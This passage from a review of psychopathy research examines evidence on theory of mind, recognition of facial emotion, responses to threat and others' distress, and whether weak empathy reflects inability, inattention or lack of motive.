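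The questionnaire measures how often people say they try to see things from someone else's side, so a person who could do it easily but rarely bothers would get a low score. Some of the questions also resemble those in psychopathy questionnaires, which can inflate the correlation.

The results depended heavily on how researchers measured psychopathy. Self-rated meanness correlated at -0.47 with perspective-taking. In the seven samples where clinicians had used a version of the Psychopathy Checklist, the correlations were -0.02 for Factor 1 and -0.08 for Factor 2, although both estimates were very imprecise. People who describe themselves as callous also tend to describe themselves as uninterested in other points of view, but this is weak evidence about whether an offender whom a clinician rates as callous can work out what someone else is thinking.

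### The review of 66 studies

A team led by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen was more sceptical in 2025, finding little evidence that people with high scores on versions of the Psychopathy Checklist differ from others in their capacity for empathy. Their review, summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, covered 66 studies with 5,711 participants in total. Of the 1,672 effects reported in these studies for general, cognitive and affective empathy, including tests of emotion recognition, only 182 (10.9 per cent) were statistically significant.

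Larsen's team counted results instead of pooling them because the studies were poorly reported. More than a third of the studies left out statistics needed for a meta-analysis, and more than a fifth of all test results were missing from the publications. The team estimated that around half of the results in a meta-analysis would have been missing or based on guesswork.

A count of null results cannot show that there is no deficit. The average study had about 87 participants. At that size, about 21 per cent of results would be significant if every true correlation were 0.126, and about 5 per cent if there were no real effects. The actual figure lies between the two. This comparison is rough, because the studies varied in size and many of the effects came from the same people.

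Larsen's team make a stronger argument by comparing large and small studies. If the deficits were real, studies with more statistical power should find them more often. Instead, 89.3 per cent of effects in the high-powered studies were null, compared with 81.5 per cent in the low-powered ones. We would expect this pattern if some of the positive results in small studies were false positives. The team also thought that many of the significant effects came from flexible analysis, in which researchers try several ways of dividing up the data.

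One of the larger prison studies fits their conclusion. Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, gave the Eyes test to 204 inmates of a Spanish prison and rated them on the PCL-R and a second clinical scale. They found no clear link between psychopathy and performance on the test. A study of this size would almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.3 but would have less than an even chance of detecting one of 0.126.

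The review and the meta-analyses therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Among offenders assessed by clinicians, any deficit in working out what others think and feel is probably small and may not exist. The evidence for a small deficit is firmer in community samples, where researchers mostly measure psychopathy with questionnaires.

### Callous boys and autistic boys

Testing Blair's proposal that autism and psychopathy are opposites requires giving both groups the same tasks. Alice Jones and colleagues did this in 2010 with boys aged 9 to 16. Some had conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits, some were autistic, and others were in comparison groups.

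The callous boys reported less fear than the comparison boys and cared less about the victims of aggression, but the two groups did not differ significantly on tests of what other people think. The autistic boys had difficulty with these tests, but they answered questions about their own emotions and about victims much as the comparison boys did. Blair's account predicts this double dissociation.

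The theory of mind comparison that Song and colleagues took from this study had only 21 callous boys and 23 controls, too few to detect a small or moderate deficit. The boys also reported their own feelings, and a boy who wants to seem tough may understate his fear. The study gives good reason to think that the two groups have different main difficulties, but it does not show that the callous boys' understanding was fully intact.

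The comparison can also misrepresent autism. Simply Psychology's *Relationship Between Psychopathy And Autism* notes that autistic people often share other people's emotions as much as anyone does, or more, but may show this in ways others do not expect. Ordinary empathy tests can miss this. The belief that autistic people lack empathy comes partly from mistaking difficulty in reading others for a lack of concern for them.

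### Whether psychopaths read people better than average

It is not clear that psychopaths manipulate people especially well, though their supposed skill at it is the main argument for the common belief that they are unusually good at reading others. Song and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may rely on assumptions about others, or on shallow flattery, without really understanding the person they are trying to influence. Flattery can work without that understanding when a swindler tries it on twenty people and needs only one of them to believe him.

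Some researchers have reported that psychopathic people are good at picking out easy victims. In a 2009 experiment, Sarah Wheeler and colleagues showed male students short films of people walking and asked them to judge how vulnerable each person was. Students with higher psychopathy scores were better at identifying the people who had been victims before. This may be a real skill, but a person can notice a hesitant walk without working out what the walker thinks or feels.

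Bold people seem to read others about as well as average, even though boldness is the trait most likely to go with superior mind-reading. A meta-analysis by Campos and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 between boldness and cognitive empathy, with a confidence interval from -0.02 to 0.08, so any advantage must be very small.

A recent study from the University of Liverpool seems to support the popular belief. For *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* (2025), Gillespie and Abu-Akel gave the MASC, which meets both of Quesque and Rossetti's criteria, to 92 healthy adults, mostly young women. They adjusted for gender, autistic traits and estimated IQ, and found that people who scored ten points higher on meanness made about two fewer errors. In particular, these people were less likely to read too much into what the characters did. The journalist Eric Dolan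 wrote in *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind-reading ability. One result was particularly surprising* (2025) that people high in meanness may "excel" at interpreting others' mental states.

The meanness scores are hard to believe. The scale normally runs from 0 to 57, and these healthy British students averaged 44. Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, used the same questionnaire in Germany, but seem to have scored each item from 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3. Converted to the usual scale, their averages were about 11 for members of the public and 19 for patients in a forensic hospital. The British students' average is more than twice that of the German patients.

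Gillespie and Abu-Akel may have accidentally reversed the scale. The true average would then be 13, which is ordinary, and meaner people would have made more errors. That would agree with Song and colleagues' meta-analysis and with a 2014 study in which Carla Sharp and Salome Vanwoerden found that callous adolescents read too much into the same film. The reversal is only an inference from the averages. Gillespie and Abu-Akel acknowledge that their scores were higher than in most community samples but treat them as genuine. Until someone checks the data or repeats the study, its result is weak support for superior mind-reading.

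### Intelligence, age and effort

A small deficit on a theory-of-mind test could have causes other than poor understanding of people, such as lower intelligence, since more intelligent people tend to do better on these tests. Song and colleagues excluded studies of people with intellectual disabilities, but they did not examine whether differences in IQ explained the correlation.

IQ is unlikely to explain the whole deficit. If intelligence correlates at 0.3 with test scores, psychopathy would have to correlate at -0.42 with intelligence to produce the -0.126 correlation between psychopathy and test scores through IQ alone. Psychologists usually find a much weaker relation between psychopathy and intelligence. IQ could still account for part of the deficit, especially in samples where the most antisocial people also have the least education.

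Age can also create misleading results. In the Spanish prison, inmates with an impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle at first seemed to do slightly better on the Eyes test. But younger inmates also did better, and the advantage disappeared once Flórez and colleagues took age into account.

Lack of effort is harder to rule out. Bored prisoners may answer at random, and people with psychopathic traits may see little reason to try hard on a test that gains them nothing. They may also understand others when asked to but fail to do so automatically in everyday life, which a test with explicit questions would not reveal. Lack of effort would probably lower scores on every kind of question, so it could explain the similar deficits that Song and colleagues found for thoughts and feelings. It fits less well with Dolan and Fullam's results, because their psychopathic offenders matched the controls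 on questions about the blunders themselves and did worse only on questions about the offended person's feelings.

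## How psychopathic people respond to fear and distress

Song and colleagues excluded tests of recognising basic facial expressions from their meta-analysis. Those expressions are central to Blair's theory, which concerns how people respond to seeing that someone else is frightened or sad.

Recognising another person's fear, reacting to their distress and being afraid oneself are different responses, and a person can have one without the others. Writers on psychopathy often run them together as a single "fear deficit". In heavy turbulence, a man on a plane may recognise the fear in another passenger's face, sweat because she is upset, and be afraid of crashing himself. An off-duty pilot in the same seat might see that she is terrified and feel for her without being afraid himself.

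According to simulation theories, people recognise an expression partly by slightly copying it with their own face, which gives them a trace of the emotion. Deming, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2022), in *An examination of autonomic and facial responses to prototypical facial emotion expressions*, cite evidence that people name expressions less accurately and more slowly when experimenters stop them from mimicking. If these theories are right, someone who rarely feels fear should also be worse at recognising it in others.

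### Recognising fear in a face

In the usual test, participants look at photographs of faces and choose the emotion from a list, such as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In a harder version, a neutral face changes in small stages into a full expression, and participants name the emotion as soon as they can. Some researchers use recordings of voices instead.

In 2008, Abigail Marsh and James Blair pooled studies of antisocial people and found them worse at recognizing fear and sadness, especially fear, according to *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others*. But psychopathic people did no worse than other antisocial people, so the deficit may not be specific to psychopathy.

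In 2012 Amy Dawel and colleagues pooled studies of psychopathy itself, covering both faces and voices. They found poorer recognition of fear, sadness, anger, happiness and disgust, according to *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy* (Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues, 2019). When they separated the two factors of psychopathy, higher scores on Factor 1, which covers callous and manipulative traits, were related only to poorer recognition of fear, while higher Factor 2 scores were related to poorer recognition of other emotions. A particular difficulty with fear is therefore more closely tied to callous and manipulative traits than to psychopathy as a whole.

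Individual studies often find no deficit in recognizing emotions. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role* covers 33 studies of facial expressions, of which 13 linked psychopathy to lower accuracy. That is more than chance would produce if each study had run a single test, but many tested several emotions and several psychopathy scores, which makes chance findings more likely. Studies of young people also point to a broad difficulty with recognizing emotions. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* reports poorer recognition of happy, angry, sad and fearful faces, and of fearful voices.

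Lower general mental ability may explain much of the difficulty psychopathic people have in recognising facial emotions. *Difficulties in facial emotion recognition* cites research that attributes the deficits largely to lower ability. It also cites a study of university students in which those with strong psychopathic traits recognised fear better than others did.

Deming and colleagues showed 88 American prisoners six-second videos of actors whose faces moved from neutral to a full expression. PCL-R scores were unrelated to how accurately the men named the emotions. The men recognised fear 96 per cent of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal a subtle problem with it. They recognised disgust only 80 per cent of the time, but accuracy was still unrelated to PCL-R scores. With 88 participants, the study had a good chance of detecting a moderate correlation but not a small one.

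Response times also show little sign of a special problem with fear. *Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* compared 21 offenders with psychopathy and 43 without. The results were about five times as likely if facial expression affected both groups' response times similarly as if it affected them differently. Men with higher PCL-R scores tended to respond slightly more slowly to fearful faces, but the trend was just as large for neutral faces, and neither trend was significant.

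Psychopathic people seem to be slightly worse than other people at naming several emotions, and the difficulty may be greatest when the expression is faint or the choice between emotions is hard. They can nearly always recognise a plainly terrified face, so if they hurt someone who is visibly afraid, failure to recognise the fear is rarely enough to explain it.

### Bodily reactions to other people's distress

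Emotional arousal makes people's palms sweat slightly, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. Researchers can measure this change with electrodes on the hand. The measure is useful for studying psychopathy because it does not depend on what people say about their feelings.

Blair (1997), in *The Psychopathic Individual*, measured the skin responses of 18 psychopathic inmates and 18 other inmates, classified with the PCL-R, as they looked at slides of people in distress, threatening slides and neutral slides. The psychopathic inmates responded less to the distress slides than the other inmates did, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their responses to the threatening or neutral slides.

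This fits Blair's view that psychopathic people respond weakly to suffering in particular. However, with 18 people in each group, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was close to a full standard deviation. The psychopathic inmates may also have had a moderately weaker response to threats, which a study this small could miss.

Later studies have given mixed results. *Reliability and Construct Validity of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory-Revised* reports that, in a Swedish sample of people without criminal records, those who scored higher on the PPI-R's coldheartedness scale had smaller skin responses to other people's pain and rated it as less unpleasant to watch. But it also describes a study in which prisoners responded more weakly to others' pain than non-prisoners did, regardless of how psychopathic they were. A weak response may therefore be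 common among offenders generally.

The heart slows briefly when something catches a person's attention, so researchers can also use heart rate to measure responses to distress. In *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses*, people with low callousness scores had larger heart-rate responses to pictures of distress than to neutral pictures. People with high scores did not, and they rated the distress pictures as affecting them less.

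Deming and colleagues cite two studies that found smaller pupil responses to emotional faces in people with the interpersonal and affective traits of psychopathy, and two that found no relation between pupil responses and psychopathic traits. In their own study, PCL-R scores were unrelated to skin conductance and heart rate, but the prisoners as a group responded no more strongly to emotional faces than to neutral ones. If actors' expressions do not affect prisoners in general, the study cannot show whether they affect psychopathic prisoners less.

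The evidence that psychopathic people have a weaker bodily response to other people's distress is suggestive, but it comes from small studies that used different measures and kinds of participants. Researchers have done much more work on how psychopathic people respond to threats against themselves.

### Lykken's buzzer and maze

In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken published an experiment on people who met Cleckley's criteria for psychopathy. He sounded a buzzer before giving participants an electric shock. After a few repetitions, most people begin to sweat when they hear the buzzer, a form of learning that psychologists call fear conditioning. The psychopathic participants sweated less than the others when they heard it.

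Lykken also built a "mental maze" with 20 steps. At each step, participants chose between four options. One moved them forward, one gave them a shock, and the other two were wrong but gave no shock. As Don Fowles explains in the Society for Psychophysiological Research's *SPR Award, 1998*, the psychopathic participants learned the correct route as quickly as the others but were worse at avoiding the shocks. Their normal learning speed makes it hard to attribute the difference to low intelligence or lack of effort. Lykken proposed that psychopathic people do not develop enough fear of punishment to restrain them.

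Hare and others later confirmed that psychopathic offenders sweat less while waiting for a shock or a loud noise. *Electrodermal reactivity in an aversive countdown task* reports that in some studies they also reacted less to the shock or noise itself. It also describes a 2005 study by Stephen Benning and colleagues in which adolescent males with high scores on the PPI's fearless dominance factor had weaker skin responses to unpleasant pictures, but not to pleasant or neutral ones. Fearless dominance is close to boldness, so a weak response may sometimes reflect calm rather than callousness.

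### Patrick's startle experiment

A sudden loud noise makes people blink. They usually blink harder if they are looking at something unpleasant, such as a picture of an attack, and less hard if it is something pleasant. This happens too quickly to control easily, and it depends partly on the amygdala.

In 1993 Christopher Patrick, Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang tested this reflex in offenders rated on the PCL-R. Pleasant pictures weakened the blink in psychopathic offenders, as they do in most people. But unpleasant pictures, which strengthen the blink in most people, also weakened it. The psychopathic men's blinks were weaker than when they looked at neutral pictures, so they were not simply ignoring the unpleasant ones. They seem to have taken an interest in the unpleasant scenes without preparing to defend themselves.

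A follow-up study in 2000 by Gary Levenston and colleagues found a similar pattern. Psychopathic and non-psychopathic prisoners differed most when the picture showed another person as a victim. These scenes made the non-psychopathic prisoners blink harder and the psychopathic prisoners blink more weakly. The result connects the research on threat with Blair's research on distress, because the person in danger was not the viewer.

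### Automatic reactions and the feeling of fear

A 2016 meta-analysis by Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Berend Bulten and Inti Brazil separated automatic responses to threat from the conscious experience of fear. For example, a driver may detect a lorry and swerve to avoid it before she has had time to feel afraid. The analysis included offenders and people from the general population.

They found evidence that psychopathic people have weaker automatic responses to threat, but not that they feel less fear. Abbott's "stark terror" in the Montreal hotel room would therefore not be unusual for a psychopath. Lykken's and Patrick's experiments do not contradict this, because they measured sweating and blinking, automatic responses that do not show how afraid a person feels. However, the evidence about felt fear comes from people's own reports, and someone with shallow emotions may use the word "afraid"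 for a milder state than other people do.

Some people with psychopathic traits may enjoy feeling afraid. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* presents evidence that people with stronger traits are drawn to frightening material and enjoy it. It also notes that attention-based theories challenge the idea that a weak response to threat reflects an emotional deficit.

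### Which traits go with a weak response to threat

Hoppenbrouwers and colleagues found no significant relation between responses to threat and either factor. Kozhuharova and colleagues reexamined the question using only studies of male offenders whom clinicians had rated on the PCL-R or its short version. They pooled measures of startle, sweating, heart rate and brain activity during tasks with threatening pictures, noises or shocks.

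Across 12 studies with 1,112 men, Factor 1 correlated at -0.22 with the response to threat (confidence interval -0.28 to -0.17), and the results were consistent between studies. The response had almost no relation to Factor 2 (-0.005, from nine studies with 801 men) or to the total score.

Martin and Dean, the imaginary prisoners, have the same total score of 26. Martin's high Factor 1 score suggests a weaker response to threat, but Dean's high Factor 2 score does not, so a researcher who looked only at total scores could miss the effect. The result counts against Lykken's view that low fear explains psychopathy as a whole. Kozhuharova and colleagues prefer a theory in which weak responses to threat contribute to Factor 1 traits and poor self-control to Factor 2 traits.

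A correlation of -0.22 is still fairly small and accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in responses. If the men formed two equal groups, a random man from the group with higher Factor 1 scores would respond more strongly than a random man from the other group about 37 per cent of the time. The estimate may slightly overstate the relation with Factor 1, because some of the studies adjusted for other variables, and adjusting for Factor 2 tends to strengthen that relation.

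### Whether the PCL-R and questionnaires give the same answer

Scores on psychopathy questionnaires poorly match clinicians' ratings of Factor 1, so the two methods might also give different results about emotion. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) tested this by looking for studies that had used both methods on the same people. Only two of the initial 1,553 articles reported both kinds of score, but unpublished scores requested from other researchers brought the total to eight studies.

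They found no significant relation between psychopathy and emotional responsiveness with either method. The table compares their estimates with those of Kozhuharova and colleagues. Negative numbers mean that people with higher psychopathy scores responded less or performed worse.

| Psychopathy score | Bodily response to threat, rated by clinicians (Kozhuharova) | Emotional tasks, rated by clinicians (Eisenbarth) | Emotional tasks, questionnaires (Eisenbarth) |
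|---|---|---|---|
| Total | -0.05 | -0.03 | 0.03 |
| Factor 1 | -0.22 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Factor 2 | -0.01 | -0.04 | -0.02 |

The two teams measured different things, so their apparent disagreement about Factor 1 may not be real. Eisenbarth and colleagues left out physiological and brain measures because too few studies had them. Their tasks included naming emotions, gambling, controlling impulses and rating one's own feelings. Someone could perform normally on all of these and still sweat less than other people before a shock. Combining such different tasks could also hide a real deficit in one of them. Even so, their results are a reason to doubt that psychopathic people have a general emotional deficit that would show up on almost any test.

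### Anger, pleasure and reward

Psychopathic people's responses to pleasant things look largely normal. Pleasant pictures weakened the startle blink in Patrick's psychopathic offenders, and Lykken's participants learned the rewarded choices at the usual speed. The fearless adolescents in Benning's study had normal skin responses to pleasant pictures. Psychopathic people may be slightly worse at recognising happiness in others, as Dawel's team found, but that is a different ability from enjoying something oneself.

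Anger also seems to be largely intact. Deming and colleagues cite a study in which young people with psychopathic traits had weaker skin responses to fearful faces but not to angry ones. As for feeling anger, the PCL-R item for poor behavioural control covers a short temper, so people who are often furious score higher on Factor 2. Eisenbarth and colleagues note that earlier studies fairly consistently linked Factor 2 to stronger emotional reactions, although their own analysis did not find this link. Cleckley's "general poverty of emotion" is therefore too broad a description of many people with high PCL-R scores.

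### Difficulty identifying one's own feelings

People with alexithymia have trouble identifying and describing their own emotions. They might notice a tight stomach before an exam and not know whether they are anxious or ill. If people understand others partly by recognising similar feelings in themselves, alexithymia could explain some of the lack of empathy in psychopathy.

In a German study of 315 members of the public and 50 forensic patients, Burghart and colleagues found that alexithymia statistically accounted for part of the relation between psychopathy and low empathy in both groups. Bolder members of the public had less alexithymia, which may partly protect their empathy. Campos and colleagues also found that boldness was associated with less alexithymia, and the other psychopathic traits with more. But meanness was still associated with less empathy after they controlled for alexithymia,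 so alexithymia cannot be the whole explanation.

Both teams relied entirely on questionnaires, a particular problem here because people with alexithymia are poor judges of their own feelings. Both also measured everything at one time, so they cannot show that alexithymia causes low empathy. Despite their higher psychopathy scores, the German patients reported about as much alexithymia and empathy as the public, after adjustment for age, sex and education.

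Alexithymia is also unlikely to explain weak responses to threat, because a person can sweat before a shock without being able to name fear. It is also more closely related to Factor 2 than to Factor 1, whereas Kozhuharova and colleagues found weak responses to threat only with Factor 1.

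## Whether the missing response is an inability, inattention or lack of motive

Blair's inmates looked at slides of people in distress, and Patrick's offenders looked at unpleasant pictures. No one in either experiment asked the men to try to feel something. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, point out that most research on emotion in psychopathy also leaves this out. Such research shows how psychopathic people normally respond, which may differ from how they can respond.

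Suppose a man snatches a handbag while its owner screams, and he shows no response to her fear. He may be unable to respond, however hard he tries. He may be so intent on the bag that he barely notices her. Or he may notice her fear and avoid dwelling on it, because feeling sorry for her would get in his way. Anyone watching him would see the same lack of response in all three cases.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

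A researcher could tell these explanations apart by showing people films of someone in pain under different conditions. The table gives the emotional response each explanation predicts in a psychopathic viewer.

| Condition | Inability | Inattention | Lack of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers watch however they like | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Viewers press a button whenever the person winces, but gain nothing by feeling anything | Weak | Ordinary | Weak |
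| Viewers have a reason to share the person's feelings, such as a reward | Weak | Ordinary | Ordinary |

Free viewing cannot separate the explanations. A reward can show whether the viewer is able to respond, but it cannot separate inattention from lack of motive, because people with a reason to respond will usually pay attention as well. Only the button-pressing condition separates those two. Telling people to empathise has the same limitation as a reward, because it both directs their attention to the victim and gives them a reason to respond, if only to please the researcher.

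### The response modulation hypothesis

In 1980 the psychologists Ethan Gorenstein and Joseph Newman compared psychopathic people to animals with damage to the septum and hippocampus, two connected brain regions. These animals avoided punishment when no reward was available, but ignored it when one was. The comparison led to the response modulation hypothesis, according to which psychopathic people who are pursuing a goal have trouble shifting their attention to anything unrelated to it, which could include a warning of danger or another person's fear. Early versions emphasised an excessive response to reward, while later ones describe a general bottleneck in attention.

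Learning experiments gave some support to the inattention explanation. Psychopathic offenders were worse than others at avoiding punished responses while they were also trying to win rewards, but the difference disappeared when avoiding punishment was their main task.

In 2010 Newman and colleagues tested the inattention hypothesis on 125 prisoners rated on the PCL-R. The prisoners watched coloured letters on a screen, knowing that an electric shock might follow one of the colours. In one condition they had to report the colour, which kept their attention on the threat, and in others they reported something else about the letters. The researchers measured how much harder the men blinked at a sudden noise when a shock was possible, an effect called fear-potentiated startle. The psychopathic prisoners' startle was normal when they attended to the colour and weak when they attended to something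 else. The results were essentially the same with Factor 1 scores instead of total scores.

In *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman (2011) tested another 87 prisoners, varying whether a sign of threat appeared before or after a competing demand on their attention. Startle was weak only if the men were already concentrating on something else when the sign appeared, which fits the idea of a bottleneck.

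Patrick's startle experiment is a problem for this account, because his offenders were looking straight at the unpleasant pictures and still blinked weakly. In 2013, Newman's team found the weak startle when psychopathic offenders saw new pictures but not familiar ones. They argued that the details of a new picture take up attention that would otherwise go to its emotional meaning. This explanation may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If looking directly at a picture does not count as attending to the threat in it, researchers need a way to decide in advance what does.

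In 2015 Sarah Francis Smith and Scott Lilienfeld pooled 94 samples with 7,340 participants and found a correlation of 0.20 between psychopathy and the problems that the hypothesis predicts. They called this a small to medium effect. It changed little when they allowed for sample size and researchers' theoretical loyalties, but they saw signs that studies favouring the hypothesis were more likely to be published. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for 4 per cent of the variation, so inattention of this kind can explain only a small part of psychopathy. The correlation is also about as large as the relation between Factor 1 and weak responses to threat, so effect size does not favour either account.

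The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Fearlessness in Psychopathy*, a summary from Newman's side of the debate, states that psychopaths show "robust, normative fear" when a threat is relevant to their goals. However, the startle experiments measured blinking while the prisoners themselves were under threat of a shock. Psychopaths might still respond weakly to someone else's pain, even when they attend to it.

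### Telling psychopathic offenders to empathise

In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues compared how the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people responded to seeing others touched. The offenders came from secure institutions in the Netherlands and were scanned in Groningen. Therapy Toronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, a copy of the journal publisher's press release, describes the experiment. Participants first watched clips as they would a favourite film. The clips showed one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. Participants then watched the clips again while trying to feel what one of the people felt. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to find which brain regions responded when they experienced the touch themselves.

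When the psychopathic offenders simply watched, these regions responded less than they did in the comparison group, but when the offenders tried to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. Christian Keysers, the senior researcher, told the BBC that psychopathic criminals have a switch for empathy and that "by default, it seems to be off" (quoted in Yandell, *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize*). The switch comparison goes further than the results, because according to the press release itself, nobody had yet established whether psychopathic people turn their empathy on and off by themselves in everyday life.

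Shane and Groat found something similar in 67 American offenders on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. They showed the offenders pictures of snakes, spiders, dead bodies and people crying, and asked them to watch naturally, to increase whatever emotion they felt, or to decrease it. When watching naturally, the high scorers responded less than the others in several brain regions. When both groups tried to increase their emotion, the high scorers did not respond less in any region. The high scorers' response when trying also did not differ significantly from the others' response when just watching.

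A larger study gave a less hopeful result. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, including 37 who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. The men saw pictures of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door, and were asked to imagine this happening to themselves or to someone else. When they imagined their own pain, several brain regions that respond to pain did so at least as strongly in the high scorers as in the low scorers. When they imagined another person's pain, many of these regions responded less in the high scorers.

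These results seem to conflict with Meffert's, but the two studies gave different instructions. Meffert's participants had to try to feel what another person felt, while Decety's only had to imagine the injury happening to someone else, which they could do without trying to feel anything. Decety's study also had no condition in which the men simply watched, so it cannot show whether imagining another person's pain strengthened their response. It does suggest that directing psychopathic people's attention to someone else's injury is not always enough to produce an ordinary response.

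### Whether the brain results show feeling

The groups in the first two studies were small. With 18 people in one group and 26 in the other, even a simple comparison would have only slightly more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The psychopathic offenders may therefore still have responded less when they tried to empathise. Shane and Groat's high-scoring group was even smaller, but they did find that the gap between the groups shrank significantly in one region, the left insula, which is active during many emotions.

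Participants can also guess what a researcher wants, so someone told to feel more may report feeling more to cooperate. Psychopathic people often have practice at telling others what they want to hear. Brain activity is harder to fake, but its meaning is less clear. Decety and colleagues note that the regions that respond to pain also respond to other striking events, so stronger activity could mean closer attention. An offender in Meffert's study could also have followed the instruction by imagining his own hand being hurt, as Decety's prisoners did without difficulty.

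Shane and Groat's own results give two reasons for caution. Trying to decrease emotion also raised activity in the insula, so effort alone can have this effect. They tried to allow for this by comparing the two instructions directly, and found more activity in the left insula and amygdala when participants tried to increase their emotion. But the groups' ratings of their own emotion did not differ significantly under any instruction. This was true even during natural watching, when the high scorers' brains responded less, so either the ratings or the scans did not accurately measure how much the men felt.

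Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, accept the idea that psychopathic people can take in others' feelings but do so only when instructed. Even so, Chang and colleagues call this interpretation of Meffert's results "somewhat speculative" because the evidence is purely neural.

A normal response under instruction also would not prove that the ability is fully normal. Someone with slight hearing loss may follow a conversation well when concentrating but miss remarks that others catch without effort. Psychopathic people might likewise need effort to produce a response that comes easily to others. The experiments are good evidence against a complete inability to respond, but they don't rule out a partial one.

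### Seeing through someone else's eyes without being asked

In 2018 Lindsey Drayton and colleagues at Yale studied spontaneous perspective-taking using a task without brain scans. They showed 106 male prisoners a human avatar standing in a room with dots on the walls. If one dot is in front of the avatar and another is behind it, the avatar can see only one dot, while the participant can see both.

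Hot Air's *How psychopaths see the world* (2018), an extract from an article in The Atlantic, explains the two effects the researchers measured. People are slower to say how many dots the avatar sees when their own view differs, which psychologists call egocentric interference. They are also slower to say how many dots they themselves see when the avatar's view differs, even though they could ignore the avatar. This effect, altercentric interference, suggests that people take in another's view without meaning to.

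The psychopathic prisoners showed the usual egocentric interference but less altercentric interference. They could work out what the avatar saw when the researchers asked, but its view affected them less when they had no need to consider it. Prisoners with less altercentric interference also tended to have more assault charges.

Arielle Baskin-Sommers, who led the research, concluded that psychopaths consider others' thoughts only if doing so helps them achieve a goal, according to Medical Xpress (2018). *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, interprets the results similarly and adds that ignoring other people's perspectives may help psychopathic people avoid the emotional consequences of harming others. But Drayton's team did not vary what the prisoners stood to gain, so the men might have ignored the avatar because it was no use to them or because their attention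 was fixed on their own task.

It is also uncertain whether the task measures mind-reading, and *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes a long dispute about this. Sceptics argue that the avatar works like an arrow, drawing attention to one side of the room without making participants think about what the avatar sees. If they are right, Drayton's team found only that psychopathic prisoners are less easily distracted, which would support the response modulation hypothesis but show little about their interest in other people. Even if the task does measure mind-reading, it concerns what someone can see, and a person who automatically notices that may still not notice what others feel.

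### Empathy as a choice

People without psychopathic traits also avoid empathy. Someone might cross the road to avoid a charity collector, or change the channel during a famine appeal, because feeling sorry would be unpleasant or expensive. In 2019 Daryl Cameron and colleagues gave people repeated choices between trying to share a photographed person's feelings and doing something else, such as describing the person's appearance. Across 11 experiments, the 1,204 participants tended to avoid empathy, especially if they found it tiring or thought they were bad at it. When the researchers led participants to believe they were good at empathy, the avoidance disappeared.

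*Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* (Keysers and Gazzola, 2014) distinguishes the ability to empathise from the propensity to do so. Someone who could share a stranger's pain but never does will be no more helpful than someone who cannot. Keysers and Gazzola suggested that propensity may be the better predictor of whether someone will make a personal sacrifice to help another person.

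Either inattention or lack of motive could explain a low propensity. Matthew Shane and Jordan Peterson proposed a motivational explanation, in which psychopathic people are skilled at playing down unpleasant information before it affects them. Shane and Groat cite evidence that ordinary people who do this have weaker startle responses, tolerate more pain and are worse at learning to avoid punishment. These are also common findings in psychopathy, so a habit of avoiding unpleasant feelings could look like an inability to have them. But this resemblance is only circumstantial evidence, and Shane and Groat's high scorers were no better than the others at reducing their emotion when asked.

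Mayer and colleagues (2018) tested whether encouraging empathy changes behaviour. They showed violent offenders and a matched comparison group some videos designed to arouse empathy and others that were not. After each video, participants played a dictator game, in which one person alone decides how much money to share with another. The empathy videos led both groups to give more. This suggests that many violent offenders can be prompted to be more generous, but many violent offenders are not psychopaths, and participants may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would share.

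A better test of the motivational explanation would vary the rewards psychopathic people get for empathising while keeping their attention on the victim. Without such a test, the evidence does not show whether they usually fail to notice others' distress or prefer not to respond to it.

### What "without caring" would mean

If psychopathic people are unable to respond to others' distress, "without caring" means that they lack a capacity, as Cleckley's comparison with colour-blindness suggests. The handbag thief could know that the woman was terrified and want to feel sorry for her, but be unable to.

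If the problem is inattention, the phrase is misleading, because the thief might care about the woman's fear if he stopped concentrating on the bag and noticed it. Inattention could explain impulsive crimes, but it doesn't explain well why a swindler would study a widow's loneliness for months to exploit it. His plan depends on her feelings, so he can hardly have overlooked them.

If the problem is motive, describing psychopathy as intact social understanding without moral motivation is close to literally true, but it doesn't explain why the motivation is missing. Most people sometimes avoid empathy because it is demanding, yet they usually find it harder to ignore someone who is suffering in front of them. If psychopathic people find it easy to ignore such suffering, the reason may be that other people's welfare matters little to them. Their lack of caring would then be a cause of their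 weak emotional response as well as a result of it.

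## How other people's distress may teach children not to harm

Other children learn early not to harm people, but a child who responds weakly to others' distress, whatever the cause, may not. Blair's theory proposes a reason.

### The violence inhibition mechanism

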